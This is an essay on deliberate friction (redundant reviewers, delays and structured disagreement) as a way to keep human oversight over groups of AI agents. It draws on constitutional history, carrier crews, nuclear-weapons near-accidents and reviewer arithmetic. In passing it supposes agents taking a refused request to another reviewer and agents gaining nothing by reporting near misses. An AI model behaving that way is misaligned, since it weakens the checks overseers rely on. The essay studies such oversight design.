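# Deliberate Friction as a Safety Measure in Organizations of AI Agents

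## What friction is and how it could buy oversight

In organizational design, friction is any step that makes work slower or more expensive but that people keep because it may prevent harm. For example, a bank may require two signatures on a large transfer, and a legislature may read a bill three times before it votes. Researchers and companies now propose similar steps for groups of AI systems that work together, because such groups can act faster than people can follow. Companies usually deploy these systems to get work done quickly, so adding friction sacrifices some of that speed in the hope that people will catch errors and misconduct before they cause damage.

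An agent is an AI model that takes actions with tools, such as editing files or sending messages, over many steps. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, describes this process as a loop: the model plans, acts, observes the outcome and starts again. A coding assistant that changes a program, runs the tests and tries something else when they fail is an agent, unlike a chatbot that answers one question and stops. An agent organization consists of several agents with different roles that communicate and work toward a common goal, with or without people among them. Commercial coding tools already contain small agent organizations, in which a lead agent splits a task and hands the parts to worker agents. Larger ones were still rare in mid-2026, when Reid and colleagues consulted companies and had not yet seen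 any that deliberately connected agents across several business functions.

Oversight is the ability of responsible people to notice what agents are doing, judge it, and stop or reverse it in time. Similarly, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list monitoring, validating, intervening and overriding. The International AI Safety Report, quoted in *The Oversight Game* (2025), defines control as the ability to oversee an AI system and "adjust or halt its behavior" when it acts in unwanted ways. Much of the difficulty is acting in time. Someone who reads the log the next morning may understand how an agent destroyed the customer database, but too late to save it. Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce intermediate actions and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. Oversight also uses up part of the value that makes agents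 worth deploying, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) point out in *Regulating AI Agents*.

Friction comes in three forms. Redundancy means having more than one person, agent or component do or check the same thing. Delay means holding an action before it takes effect. Disagreement means arranging for somebody to object and for somebody else to hear the objection. One procedure can combine all three. For example, two agents might review a change to a program, the change waits until both have answered, and if they disagree, the decision goes to a person. The three forms are still worth separating because each protects differently and fails for different reasons.

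### The argument from the separation of powers

The argument for inefficiency as a protection is much older than computers. Its best-known statement is Justice Louis Brandeis's dissent in *Myers v. United States* (1926). In 1920 the Postmaster General, on the President's direction, had removed a postmaster named Frank Myers without the Senate's consent, which an 1876 statute required. The U.S. Supreme Court held that requirement unconstitutional. Brandeis wrote in his dissent that the convention of 1787 adopted the separation of powers "not to promote efficiency, but to preclude the exercise of arbitrary power". On his reading, the framers counted on "inevitable friction" between the branches of government to save the people from autocracy.

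The argument holds even if the President is usually right. A consent rule somewhat delays removals made for good reasons, but it prevents a President with bad reasons from acting alone. Brandeis also thought that critics exaggerated the delay, since the President could suspend an officer at any moment and name a temporary replacement. The friction applied to permanent removal, while suspension, which could be reversed, stayed quick. Still, a check that is sound in principle can do little against the abuse that prompted it. Reformers had proposed requiring the Senate's consent to removals as one of several remedies for the spoils system, the practice of giving public offices to political supporters, and Brandeis wrote that experience had shown none of them to be effective.

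*Federalist 62* (1788), one of the essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay wrote in support of the new US Constitution, defends a second legislative chamber as a check of this kind. It argues that a second chamber "doubles the security to the people" because a corrupt scheme would need the agreement of two bodies instead of one, and that the more the two bodies differ, the greater the protection. "Doubles" is a figure of speech, and simple arithmetic shows that the actual gain can be much larger or much smaller.

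### Redundancy and the two kinds of error

Suppose three reviewers examine every action an agent proposes, each misses 20% of the harmful ones, and an action goes ahead only if all three approve. If their misses are independent, so that one reviewer's miss makes another's no more likely, the probability that a harmful action gets past all three is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%. With one reviewer it would be 20%, which is 25 times higher.

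Now suppose that a tenth of each reviewer's misses have a shared cause that makes all three miss the same harmful action, such as a misleading summary they all rely on. That cause alone lets through 2% of harmful actions. In the other 98% of cases, each reviewer misses about 18.4%, which keeps the individual rate at 20%, and all three miss together about 0.6% of the time. The total is roughly 2.6%, more than three times the figure for independent reviewers. Adding reviewers can reduce the 0.6% but not the 2%. Mistakes that several checkers tend to make on the same cases are called correlated errors, and language models are prone to them.

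Reviewers make a false approval when they let a harmful action through and a false rejection when they block a harmless one. If each of the three independently blocks 5% of harmless actions and all must approve, then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%, of harmless actions get through and about 14% are blocked. In *The Federalist 73* (1788), Hamilton accepted this tradeoff for the presidential veto, expecting the benefit of preventing a number of bad laws to outweigh the harm of "defeating a few good laws". *Federalist 62* likewise grants that the second chamber might sometimes be "injurious as well as beneficial".

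Whether adding reviewers is worthwhile depends on how common harmful actions are and how much damage they do. If 10 out of 1,000 actions are harmful, a single reviewer lets 2 of them through and blocks about 50 harmless ones. Three reviewers who must all approve an action let almost no harmful ones through but block about 141 harmless ones. The two extra reviewers therefore stop about 2 more harmful actions and block about 90 more harmless ones. That is worthwhile if a harmful action could lose every customer record, but not if it would only misspell a heading.

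The rule for combining verdicts matters as much as the number of reviewers. In *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (1986), the economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz study how firms choose among investment projects. They compare hierarchies, in which a project needs approval at every level, with polyarchies, in which any one of several decision makers can accept a project, even if another has rejected it. In both, people sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and the arrangement determines how those individual errors add up. The table applies this distinction to the reviewers above, assuming their errors are independent.

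| Rule | Harmful actions approved | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 20% | 5% |
| All three must approve (hierarchy) | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Two of three must approve | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three may approve (polyarchy) | 48.8% | 0.01% |

Under the last rule, three reviewers let through more than twice as much harm as one reviewer working alone. An organization can adopt this rule by accident if it lets an agent take a refused request to another reviewer. Its three reviewers then work as a polyarchy, although they appear to provide three layers of protection. The majority rule improves on the single reviewer in both columns, but it stops far less harm than unanimity does.

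Reviews also take time. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) weighs the gain from further evaluation against its expense and asks how large a committee should be and how much consensus it should require. Three reviewers in sequence approve the same actions as a committee of three that must be unanimous, but the sequence can stop at the first refusal. With the figures above, a harmful action then takes 1.24 reviews on average and a harmless one 2.85. When nearly all actions are harmless, the sequence saves little labor, and each action waits for up to three reviews in a row.

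*Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) argues that enough fallible reviewers, suitably arranged, could in principle get every decision right, provided that their individual judgments are better than random. Cost is then the only obstacle. Sah's *Fallibility in Human Organizations* (1991) compares this result with a theorem by Edward Moore and Claude Shannon on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. The theorem requires an infinite number of parts, which would cost an infinite amount. AI reviewers lower the cost somewhat, since another copy of a model is far cheaper than another employee. But the result also assumes that reviewers make independent errors, and another copy of the same model is about the least independent reviewer an organization could add.

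### Delay and the length of the queue

A delay improves safety only if someone uses the time to check the action. Suppose agents propose 200 actions an hour and a reviewer can read 40. If the company holds every action until the reviewer approves it, 160 unread actions pile up in the first hour. After an eight-hour shift there are 1,280, which would take 32 hours to read. The agents' useful output has fallen by four fifths, and the company will soon look for a faster process. It can ask the reviewer to keep pace, which leaves 18 seconds for each action instead of 90, or it can release actions unread after a set wait. Either way, the actions are delayed, but most get little or no review.

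Suppose the company instead holds only the 20 actions an hour that nobody could undo, such as payments, deletions and messages to customers. The reviewer has three minutes for each and no lasting backlog. The other 180 go ahead at once, and people can reverse the bad ones when they find them.

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a similar choice with 125 actions by coding agents and a reviewer who is reliable up to a fixed number of reviews and then steadily less so. With a capacity of 25 reviews, sending every action to the reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Sending only the riskiest 64%, as ranked by an automatic score, let 42% through. Turan assumed the reviewer's decline, as a stand-in for approval fatigue, and chose actions that were hard for the automatic filter, so the percentages are a poor guide to real offices. The finding that more requests for approval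 reduce protection past a certain load follows from the assumed decline.

The effect of a delay also depends on what it slows. If every action must wait one hour, 200 actions still come due every hour, only later. Limiting how many actions the agents may start reduces that number. Reid and colleagues suggest setting a maximum load for each reviewer. When work exceeds it, the system has to slow down, pause its low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers.

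Automatic checks can also fill the queue. If three AI reviewers must all approve each action and a person looks at whatever they block, false rejections alone send the person about 28 of every 200 actions an hour. With five AI reviewers, the person gets about 45, which is more than they can read. Adding redundant reviewers may therefore use up the attention that the organization's delays were meant to protect.

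Selective delay also has precedents in constitutional thought. Hamilton, in *Federalist No. 70*, favored a large legislature because it was better suited to deliberation, and a single executive because one person can act with "decision, activity, secrecy, and despatch". Brandeis drew a similar distinction between suspending an officer and removing one. With agents, a harder practical question is who sorts the actions that should wait from those that shouldn't. In the example, if the sorting misses one irreversible action in ten, two an hour go ahead unread, even though each of the others gets three careful minutes of review.

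### Disagreement as a guide to where to look

Under a unanimity rule, a single objection stops an action, whether or not anyone learns the reason. An overseer can also use disagreement to find the few actions, out of many, that deserve a person's time. Suppose the same three reviewers separately judge 1,000 actions, 10 of them harmful, and the actions are then sorted by number of objections. The expected counts are as follows.

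| Objections | Harmful actions | Harmless actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 849 |
| One | 1.0 | 134 |
| Two | 3.8 | 7 |
| Three | 5.1 | 0.1 |

A person who reads only the actions with at least two objections reads about 16 and finds about 9 of the 10 harmful ones. Sixteen actions picked at random would usually contain none. Single objections are a much poorer guide. Only about one in 135 of the actions with one objection is harmful, though that is still a far higher rate than among the actions nobody questioned. These results depend on the reviewers judging independently. If they see one another's answers and conform, most of the actions in the middle rows move to the top or the bottom, and the overseer loses the ranking. If all three reviewers miss a harmful action for the same reason, it ends up in the top row, where nobody has any reason to look.

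Objections can also show that reviewers disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions in three roles: a cautious reviewer, a pragmatic one and a strict compliance officer. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of them safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe. Agreement among the three was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level of chance and 1 is perfect. The disagreements were concentrated among borderline actions, such as installing a software package. These reviewers were simulated, and people might divide differently. Still, more computation will not settle how much risk a company should take, so such disputes are good candidates for a person's limited time.

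The roles also have a weakness. A reviewer that is disposed to object will object to harmless actions nearly as often as to harmful ones, so the overseer learns to discount its objections. The same happens with an appointed devil's advocate that attacks every proposal. Such dissenters can help only through the reasons they give, because the objection itself carries no information.

### What each form needs in order to work

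Redundancy requires reviewers who fail for different reasons. Separate reviewers can still fail for the same reason if they all read the same summary or, if they are agents, run on the same model. Each reviewer also has to examine the action itself rather than assume the others have. Companies have long separated duties so that nobody can both initiate and approve a consequential action. Reid and colleagues recommend extending this practice to agents, but warn that many agents created from a single specification will all share its flaws. Mitchell and colleagues add that a reviewer should not benefit from the approval.

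Delay improves oversight only if a reviewer has attention to spare, irreversible actions can be reliably identified, and someone has the authority to stop them. Identifying these actions is hard because a series of reversible steps can have an irreversible result. The delay must also prevent more harm than it causes. For example, if a company holds an urgent security fix for three hours, its systems remain vulnerable during that time.

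Disagreement has to start from independent judgments and last until it reaches someone who can act on it. Blind voting, in which agents answer before seeing any other answer, protects that independence. Mitchell and colleagues propose a similar measure for people, who would record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation. Neither measure helps if the other agents later persuade the dissenter to change its answer, or if the objection goes into a log that nobody reads.

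All three forms also work only if the organization keeps accepting the delays they cause. In the example with 1,000 actions, a manager who insists on unanimity has about 141 pieces of good work held up and can count the hours lost on each. The rule also blocks about 10 harmful actions, but the manager can only guess how much damage they would have done.

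## Aircraft carriers and nuclear weapons: the dispute over redundancy in dangerous work

People who do dangerous work together notice one another, so an extra colleague can make them more careful or less careful. Simple redundancy calculations leave out both effects because they use a fixed error rate for each reviewer. Social scientists have argued since the 1980s about which effect is stronger. Some studied crews that handle fast and explosive equipment with few accidents, and credited the crews' spare people and constant cross-checks. Others studied accidents and near-accidents, many involving nuclear weapons, and concluded that added safeguards can create new ways to fail.

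The first group began its work in 1984 at the University of California, Berkeley. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* recounts that the political scientist Todd La Porte, a former Marine pilot, arranged fieldwork aboard two US Navy aircraft carriers for himself, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin. They also studied air traffic control and a Californian electricity grid. They used the term "high-reliability organizations" for organizations that do dangerous work with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect from its hazards.

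### How a carrier lands an aircraft

A carrier's deck is too short for a jet to stop with its brakes, so a hook under the jet's tail has to catch a steel cable stretched across the deck. Machinery below the deck, called the arresting gear, resists the cable as it runs out, and the crew must set that resistance for each aircraft's weight and speed. Too much resistance can pull the hook out of the aircraft, and too little may let the aircraft roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

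*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how the crew guards against a wrong setting on the arresting engines. Someone first identifies the incoming aircraft. Four teams in separate compartments then set the four engines by hand, so that one team's slip affects only one engine. Crew members repeat the settings in the control tower and at the platform of the landing signal officer, who guides the pilot down. As many as a dozen people around the ship may be following on several communication channels. The experienced ones pay little attention to routine chatter but react almost instantly to anything out of place. A mistake that affected all four engines could come only from the tower, which has further cross-checks.

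Even the lowest-ranked sailor on deck who sees a danger has the authority and the duty to suspend flight operations without asking a superior. If this interrupts a landing, the pilot flies around and tries again. Officers may later criticize the decision, but they don't punish a sailor for a mistaken halt, and they often publicly congratulate one who was right. A false rejection therefore does little harm to the ship or to the sailor who made it.

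Authority shifts in a similar way in the rest of the work. On paper the ship is a steep hierarchy, and the researchers expected salutes and formal orders. During flight operations they found a much flatter organization, in which whoever knew the most about a problem tended to settle it. Officers planned the next day's flights by arguing, in person and by phone. Each resisted demands that would endanger his own unit while pressing the others for as much support as possible, and a senior officer gave a direct order only when they could not agree.

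This friction causes very little delay. On a busy day the crew makes between 600 and 1,000 engine settings, or four for each of 150 to 250 landings, and checks them as each aircraft approaches. It does require more people, some of whom are "just watching" a colleague's job. Some units normally work below capacity so that they can take over if another fails, and many officers know several jobs besides their own.

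Preparing a carrier to deploy also takes time. Its crew turns over almost completely in about 40 months, and the ship spends weeks at sea retraining, first with single aircraft and then with increasing numbers. When the Navy cut two weeks from one ship's preparation to save money, the crew had to finish training in the middle of a demanding exercise, and the researchers judged the risks to be visibly higher. They still thought the constant turnover helped safety, because newcomers question routines, experienced sailors defend them, and the argument keeps both from growing complacent.

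Karl Weick and Kathleen Sutcliffe, who study organizations, later condensed research of this kind into five principles. *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (Dietterich, 2018) summarizes an early version. Preoccupation with failure means studying every near miss and treating a quiet period as a sign that people aren't looking hard enough. Reluctance to simplify means keeping people with different backgrounds on the team, so that an odd event gets more than one explanation. Sensitivity to operations means that a small group always knows what is happening. Commitment to resilience means practicing improvised responses to surprises. Deference to expertise means letting whoever has the relevant knowledge make the decision, regardless of rank.

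### What the carrier studies can establish

By April 1987 the carrier *Enterprise* had made 250,000 arrested landings, which required about a million settings of its arresting-gear engines, with no recorded loss of an aircraft to a wrong setting. This record is weak evidence that the ship was safer than a typical carrier. Experienced crew members estimated that perhaps six or seven serious setting errors had occurred across the US fleet in 20 years, which Rochlin and colleagues converted to a rate of about one in a million settings. At that rate, a typical ship would have about a 37% chance of making a million settings without a serious error.

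The more important gap is that crews did not have to report a wrong setting if they corrected it in time, so nobody knows how often that happened. Without that number, nobody can tell how much the extra watchers contributed and how much came from good training or equipment. The Navy's longer record doesn't separate these effects either. The Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015, according to Flight Safety Australia, but between those years it also introduced angled decks, better landing aids and different aircraft.

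The researchers also chose organizations because they were safe. Leveson, Dulac and colleagues (2009) point out in *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* that a sample chosen this way cannot show which practices made the organizations safe. If organizations with poor records also had spare watchers and a right to halt, those practices would not explain the difference in safety. The Berkeley team called its conclusions preliminary, particularly because it had made few comparisons. *Organizing for Reliability*, a later work from Roberts's field, acknowledges that the units first studied did not necessarily represent the larger organizations around them.

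In 2001 the US Navy submarine *Greeneville* surfaced beneath a Japanese fisheries training ship and sank it, killing nine people. According to the newsletter of the Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003), the sonar operator and another technician had a duty to question their captain's actions, but neither did. The foundation says the crew went from high to low reliability within hours. A formal right to object evidently does little good if subordinates are unwilling to use it.

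The carriers also had advantages that few other organizations share. La Porte and his colleague Paula Consolini wrote in 1991 that people in high-reliability organizations "know almost everything technical about what they are doing." Leveson and colleagues quote this as a reason to doubt that the practices will work elsewhere. An organization with nearly complete knowledge of its technology can reduce risk by ordinary engineering methods, but most organizations have to operate without such knowledge. Although the crews changed constantly, the carriers' equipment changed slowly, so the Navy had decades to learn from experience. The researchers were also aboard in peacetime, when the Navy could postpone flights in bad weather without losing customers to a competitor.

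A better test would have observers score organizations on the five principles before any serious failure occurs, as *High reliability organizations* (2019) suggests. Hospitals have come closer to a proper test, since many counted patients before and after adopting a particular practice, but they tested single practices rather than all five principles.

The most encouraging result came from intensive care units in Michigan. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost and colleagues, 2006) describes a program that introduced a checklist and five simple precautions for inserting catheters into large veins. Staff were to stop a doctor who skipped a step, except in an emergency. In the 103 units that reported data, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use within 18 months. However, the study had no control group.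 *Matching Michigan* (Bion and colleagues, 2013) examined a similar program in English hospitals and found that infections were already falling in units that had not yet started it.

Surgical checklists show how results can shrink as a practice spreads. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals around the world introduced a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 200,000 operations at 101 hospitals before and after they adopted checklists. Deaths went from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that chance could explain, and complications hardly changed, although the hospitals reported that they almost always used the checklist. One plausible explanation is that some teams ticked the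 boxes without doing the checks.

### Normal accidents and the test on nuclear weapons

The sociologist Charles Perrow had reached a gloomier conclusion in *Normal Accidents* (1984), which he wrote after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems that are both interactively complex and tightly coupled. In an interactively complex system, parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly understand. In a tightly coupled one, each event leads to the next so fast that there is little time to intervene. He called such accidents "normal" because they follow from how the system works, even if they are rare.

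Perrow thought that better management could not solve this problem. Complexity calls for people on the spot who can investigate and improvise, whereas tight coupling calls for central control and immediate obedience, and he doubted that one organization could provide both. Carrier crews seem to do so by switching between the two as conditions change. Perrow also objected to redundancy itself, because every backup is another part that can interact with the rest, so a safeguard against simple failures may make complicated ones more likely.

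Scott Sagan, a political scientist, tested the two views against the history of US nuclear weapons in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found a long series of near-accidents, including some in which several safeguards failed at once. This history should have favored the optimists, because the armed forces had money, discipline and strong reasons to prevent an accident.

A false alarm occurred on October 28, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis. Radar operators in New Jersey were running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba when a real satellite appeared on their screens. They reported an attack on Florida. They should have been able to check this against other radars, but those weren't working, and nobody had warned them that the satellite was due. The alarm ended only when the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion.

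Sagan's best-known example is the 1968 crash of a B-52 bomber near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. Since the late 1950s, the Strategic Air Command had experimented with keeping some nuclear-armed B-52s constantly in the air. According to the National Security Archive, its commander saw these flights as insurance against a Soviet attack on the bombers' bases. The bomber at Thule was also there to watch the base's radar station, which would detect Soviet missiles. If the station suddenly went silent, the crew circling overhead could look down and tell commanders whether an attack or a broken cable was to blame.

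On January 21 a fire broke out in the cabin. The seven crew members abandoned the bomber, and one of them died. The plane crashed onto the sea ice about seven miles from the base with four thermonuclear bombs aboard. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off and scattered plutonium, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been one close enough to destroy the station, the radar link would have gone dead, commanders would have lost contact with the bomber that was there to prevent a false alarm, and sensors at the base would have signaled a nuclear detonation. One American accident would have given commanders three false indications of a Soviet attack.

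How much this proves depends on the safeguard. The backup warning system had a dangerous flaw that its designers overlooked, but the bombs' own safety design worked. The blog post *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes Sagan's conclusion that the military had performed "with less success than we knew" but with more success than anyone should reasonably have expected. He attributed the problems to inherent limits of organizations rather than to incompetence.

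### Three ways that safeguards can backfire

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many experts urged the United States to post more guards at its nuclear facilities. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, Sagan (2004) gave three reasons why more guards could make the facilities less secure.

The first is shared failure, in which an added part can bring down all the others. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, explains it with Sagan's example of aircraft engines. A second engine protects against the first one stopping, but each extra engine could also catch fire and destroy the aircraft. Similarly, an added guard could be an insider who helps the attackers. If each guard has a 1% chance of being an insider, a force of five has about a 5% chance of including at least one, and a force of twenty has about an 18% chance.

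Correlated errors only limit how much an additional reviewer can help, whereas here each addition makes the shared failure more likely. But whether a single insider is enough to cause disaster also depends on the number of guards. In *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, a reply to Sagan, Bunn (2004) notes that one traitor among five guards facing three attackers would be a serious problem, while one among twenty probably would not.

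A larger force can also make better use of the two-person rule, which forbids anyone to be alone with a nuclear weapon. Anyone who wants to misuse one must then find an accomplice or overcome a witness. The United States routinely enforces the rule when people handle the weapons, and Bunn mentions that Russian guard forces require three people. A facility with too few guards on duty may be unable to spare the second person. The rule is the simplest form of redundancy, and it works best against deliberate misconduct, since the second person helps against an honest mistake only if they are watching.

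Sagan's second concern was that people may try less hard because they expect others to do the job, which he called social shirking. Psychologists found a similar effect in experiments, where bystanders were slower to help in an emergency when others were present. In Sagan's illustrative model, a single guard has a 75% chance of stopping an attack, and each additional guard reduces everyone's chance by 15 percentage points. Bunn compared this with milder assumptions, in which each new guard leaves the others 85% or 95% as effective as before. The table shows the chance that at least one guard succeeds, if their successes are independent.

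| Guards | Each loses 15 points per added guard | Each keeps 85% per added guard | Each keeps 95% per added guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a second guard helps, a third does slight harm, and six guards are useless. Under the mildest assumption, protection keeps improving as guards are added. No public data showed which assumption was closest to the truth, and Bunn suspected that the first few extra guards might make each guard more reliable. Guards at some US plants had said they would probably run from an attack because they expected to lose, and they might stay and fight if they had more colleagues.

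An incident three years after Sagan's paper looks much like shirking. In August 2007, airmen at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota were preparing 12 cruise missiles for a flight to Louisiana for retirement. All 12 were supposed to carry dummy warheads, but the airmen relied on an outdated schedule and took six that still had nuclear ones. The storage crew did not do the required inspection, and the crews that towed and loaded the missiles didn't notice the nuclear warheads. The loaded bomber spent the night on the runway apron without the guards that nuclear weapons require. Before takeoff, a navigator examined only the six missiles under the right wing, which had the dummy warheads, and signed for all 12. About 36 hours passed before a crew in Louisiana discovered the error.

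Each of these people could reasonably have assumed that somebody earlier had checked, and the outdated schedule gave them all the same wrong expectation. In such a case, shirking and shared failure are hard to separate and reinforce each other. The special rules for nuclear weapons offered no protection, because people apply those rules only when they know they are handling a nuclear weapon.

Sagan's third reason is greater risk-taking, or overcompensation: people who feel safer may go faster or work in worse conditions, and so lose the protection they gained. Neither Thule nor Minot shows this clearly. The Air Force may have stored live and dummy warheads together partly because warheads went through so many inspections between the bunker and the runway, but that is conjecture. The space shuttle *Challenger* is a better example. According to Leveson and colleagues, its managers were more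 willing to launch in cold weather because the rocket joints had a backup seal.

Ghaffarzadegan built the three mechanisms into a computer simulation of a guard force that keeps hiring whenever people feel unsafe. Shared failure made security rise and then fall as guards were added. Shirking wasted guards and worsened the effect of shared failure. Greater risk-taking did not reverse the gains in security by itself, but it made the system more vulnerable to such a reversal. The fall in security depends on the assumption that the organization can supervise only a fixed number of guards, so that infiltration becomes more likely as the force grows. A possible remedy is therefore to expand supervision along with the number of guards.

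Real exercises would be more informative. Bunn recommended using the mock attacks that US facilities already undergo to measure how protection changes with the number of guards. Both sides in these attacks carry equipment similar to laser tag. The main limitation of these exercises is that guards who know a test is coming are unlikely to shirk.

### The replies, and a criticism of both sides

In 1994, La Porte and Rochlin answered one critic in *A Rejoinder to Perrow*, and La Porte separately answered another, Sagan, in *A Strawman Speaks Up*. They objected that they had never promised an end to accidents. They had described the unusual effort some organizations make to keep accidents rare, and had not offered a general theory that such effort always succeeds. On this reading the two sides are compatible, because a crew can delay even an inevitable accident for a very long time.

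This defense is fair, but it makes the dispute nearly impossible to settle with examples. Leveson and colleagues observe that Sagan's near-accidents could be evidence either that the military was lucky or that its safeguards worked. Perrow's classification of industries has a similar problem. He counted nuclear weapons and aircraft among the complex, tightly coupled systems, yet no nuclear weapon has detonated by accident, and airliners rarely crash. Oil refineries and mines, which he placed in safer categories, have had many accidents.

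Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, and her coauthors believe that both sides misjudged the systems they studied. Air traffic control looks tightly coupled, but it is safe because its designers loosened the coupling. They divided the sky into sectors, restricted what passes between them and kept aircraft far enough apart for a controller to correct a mistake before it matters. The carriers likewise had room to delay or divert aircraft in peacetime. Such spacing is a form of friction that protects people without adding checkers. Loosely coupled designs are often less efficient, so engineers don't use them everywhere.

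Leveson and colleagues also distinguish reliability, which means that each part meets its specification, from safety, which means that the whole system avoids unacceptable losses. The Mars Polar Lander crashed although every part worked as designed. Its legs produced a brief signal as they unfolded, and the software treated the signal as a landing and shut off the engines before the lander reached the surface. A second copy of the software would have done the same. Leveson and colleagues therefore rank redundancy among the least effective and most expensive ways to improve safety. It helps with random failures of individual parts, as on the carriers. They prefer to address design errors by removing the hazard, simplifying the system or installing an interlock, a device that makes a dangerous sequence of actions impossible.

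One criticism of giving people low in an organization the right to halt work is that it is safe only when stopping leads to a safe state. On an aircraft carrier, a sailor can safely stop a landing without knowing what is happening elsewhere, because an aircraft that goes around over open sea is almost always out of danger. At busy airports, however, pilots who abandoned landings have come close to other aircraft taking off from crossing runways. Where stopping isn't safe, someone has to redesign the system so that it is, or give the decision to a person who can see the whole operation.

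### Applying the research to agents

Thomas Dietterich was one of the first computer scientists to apply this research to AI. In 2018 he argued that an AI system and the people around it should together form a high-reliability organization. He wanted AI systems that combine several different models, watch for near misses and pass a problem to the person best able to handle it. He also proposed that the systems monitor the human team for complacency and overconfidence, and that they have the power to halt operations, as the sailor does. This would raise the same question of whether halting is safe.

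Dietterich's most practical recommendation is to keep AI out of settings where the surrounding organization cannot be reliable. When police in South Wales used face recognition at 15 public events, it identified 234 people with outstanding warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. Dietterich could imagine procedures that would make this acceptable, such as having a person check every alarm. But he could not imagine how an officer with a body camera, facing someone who might be armed, would do the same. Whether the same error rate is acceptable therefore depends on whether anyone has time to check the alarms.

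Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) apply the five principles directly to agents in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*. They suggest that a group of coding agents should run a program before accepting a change and have several agents examine its critical parts. To reflect preoccupation with failure, they would give the highest reward for code that works as a whole and reduce or skip rewards for single steps. This may miss part of what the principle meant on the carriers, where people also learned from errors that did no damage. An agent rewarded only for final success gains nothing by reporting a near miss. Xian and colleagues do caution that agents cannot simply copy the structure of human organizations, and that having every agent look for failures requires more capable agents.

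*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that breaks a task into small steps, runs each step several times and takes the most common answer. It presents this consensus as deference to expertise. On a carrier, however, deference to expertise means that one well-placed sailor can overrule everybody else, which is nearly the opposite of a majority vote. If only one run out of five detects a real danger, the system discards that warning.

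Using people and AI to check each other is more promising, as long as the company accounts for shirking, Sagan's second mechanism. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) argues that even a mediocre AI checker can greatly reduce errors if it and the person tend to miss different hazards. For example, if the person misses 20% of hazards, the AI misses 30%, and their errors are independent, together they miss 6%. If the person relaxes because the AI is also checking, and misses 40%, together they miss 12%, which is still better than the person's original 20%. The benefit disappears only if the person misses two thirds of hazards. Moderate shirking is therefore tolerable, but a company needs to measure the person's performance again after the AI arrives.

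Agents meet some of the carriers' conditions easily. A developer can give every agent the power to halt and never penalize mistaken stops in training. Agents can also watch several channels constantly without getting bored, and spare agents cost little. Copying solves turnover, since a new agent can start with everything its predecessor knew. But then there is no newcomer to ask why the crew does things this way. Copies also lack the differences in training and experience that a carrier's watchers had.

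Stable technology and nearly complete technical knowledge are harder to obtain. Developers replace models often, and nobody can yet explain a large model's behavior in as much detail as a chief petty officer can explain an arresting engine. Agents also act too quickly for people to follow them the way a dozen people can follow a landing by ear. People can still limit in advance what each agent can reach and how quickly its actions can affect the others, much as air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart.

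Whether an agent can stop safely depends on its task. A coding agent working on a separate copy of a program can stop at any time, and the worst result is wasted work. An agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave them split between two systems. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) points to machines in other fields that switch to a reduced but safe mode when uncertainty is too high. For the customer records, that could mean keeping the old system intact until someone has checked the new one. The company would pay for two systems for a while, but any agent or employee could stop the move without first understanding the whole operation.

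## Independently written programs and language models that fail together

A second copy of a program, such as the Mars Polar Lander's, repeats any mistake in the first. One remedy is N-version programming, in which several teams each write a program to the same specification, a computer runs the programs side by side, and the system acts on the majority's answer. The method works best if separately written programs fail independently.

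By the mid-1980s some engineers were relying on independently written programs to fail independently of one another. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) mentions paired programs that controlled the wing flaps of the Airbus A310, and others that set railway signals around Gothenburg and turned them red whenever the two programs disagreed. Some engineers argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program needed to be, and one suggestion was to buy versions by mail order from hobbyists. John Knight and Nancy Leveson doubted that the failures were independent. Leveson later ranked redundancy among the weakest safety measures.

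### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

To test whether separately written programs fail independently, Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write the same program. It had to read simulated radar points, check 15 mostly geometric conditions, and decide whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students could consult any book but could not discuss the work with one another. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

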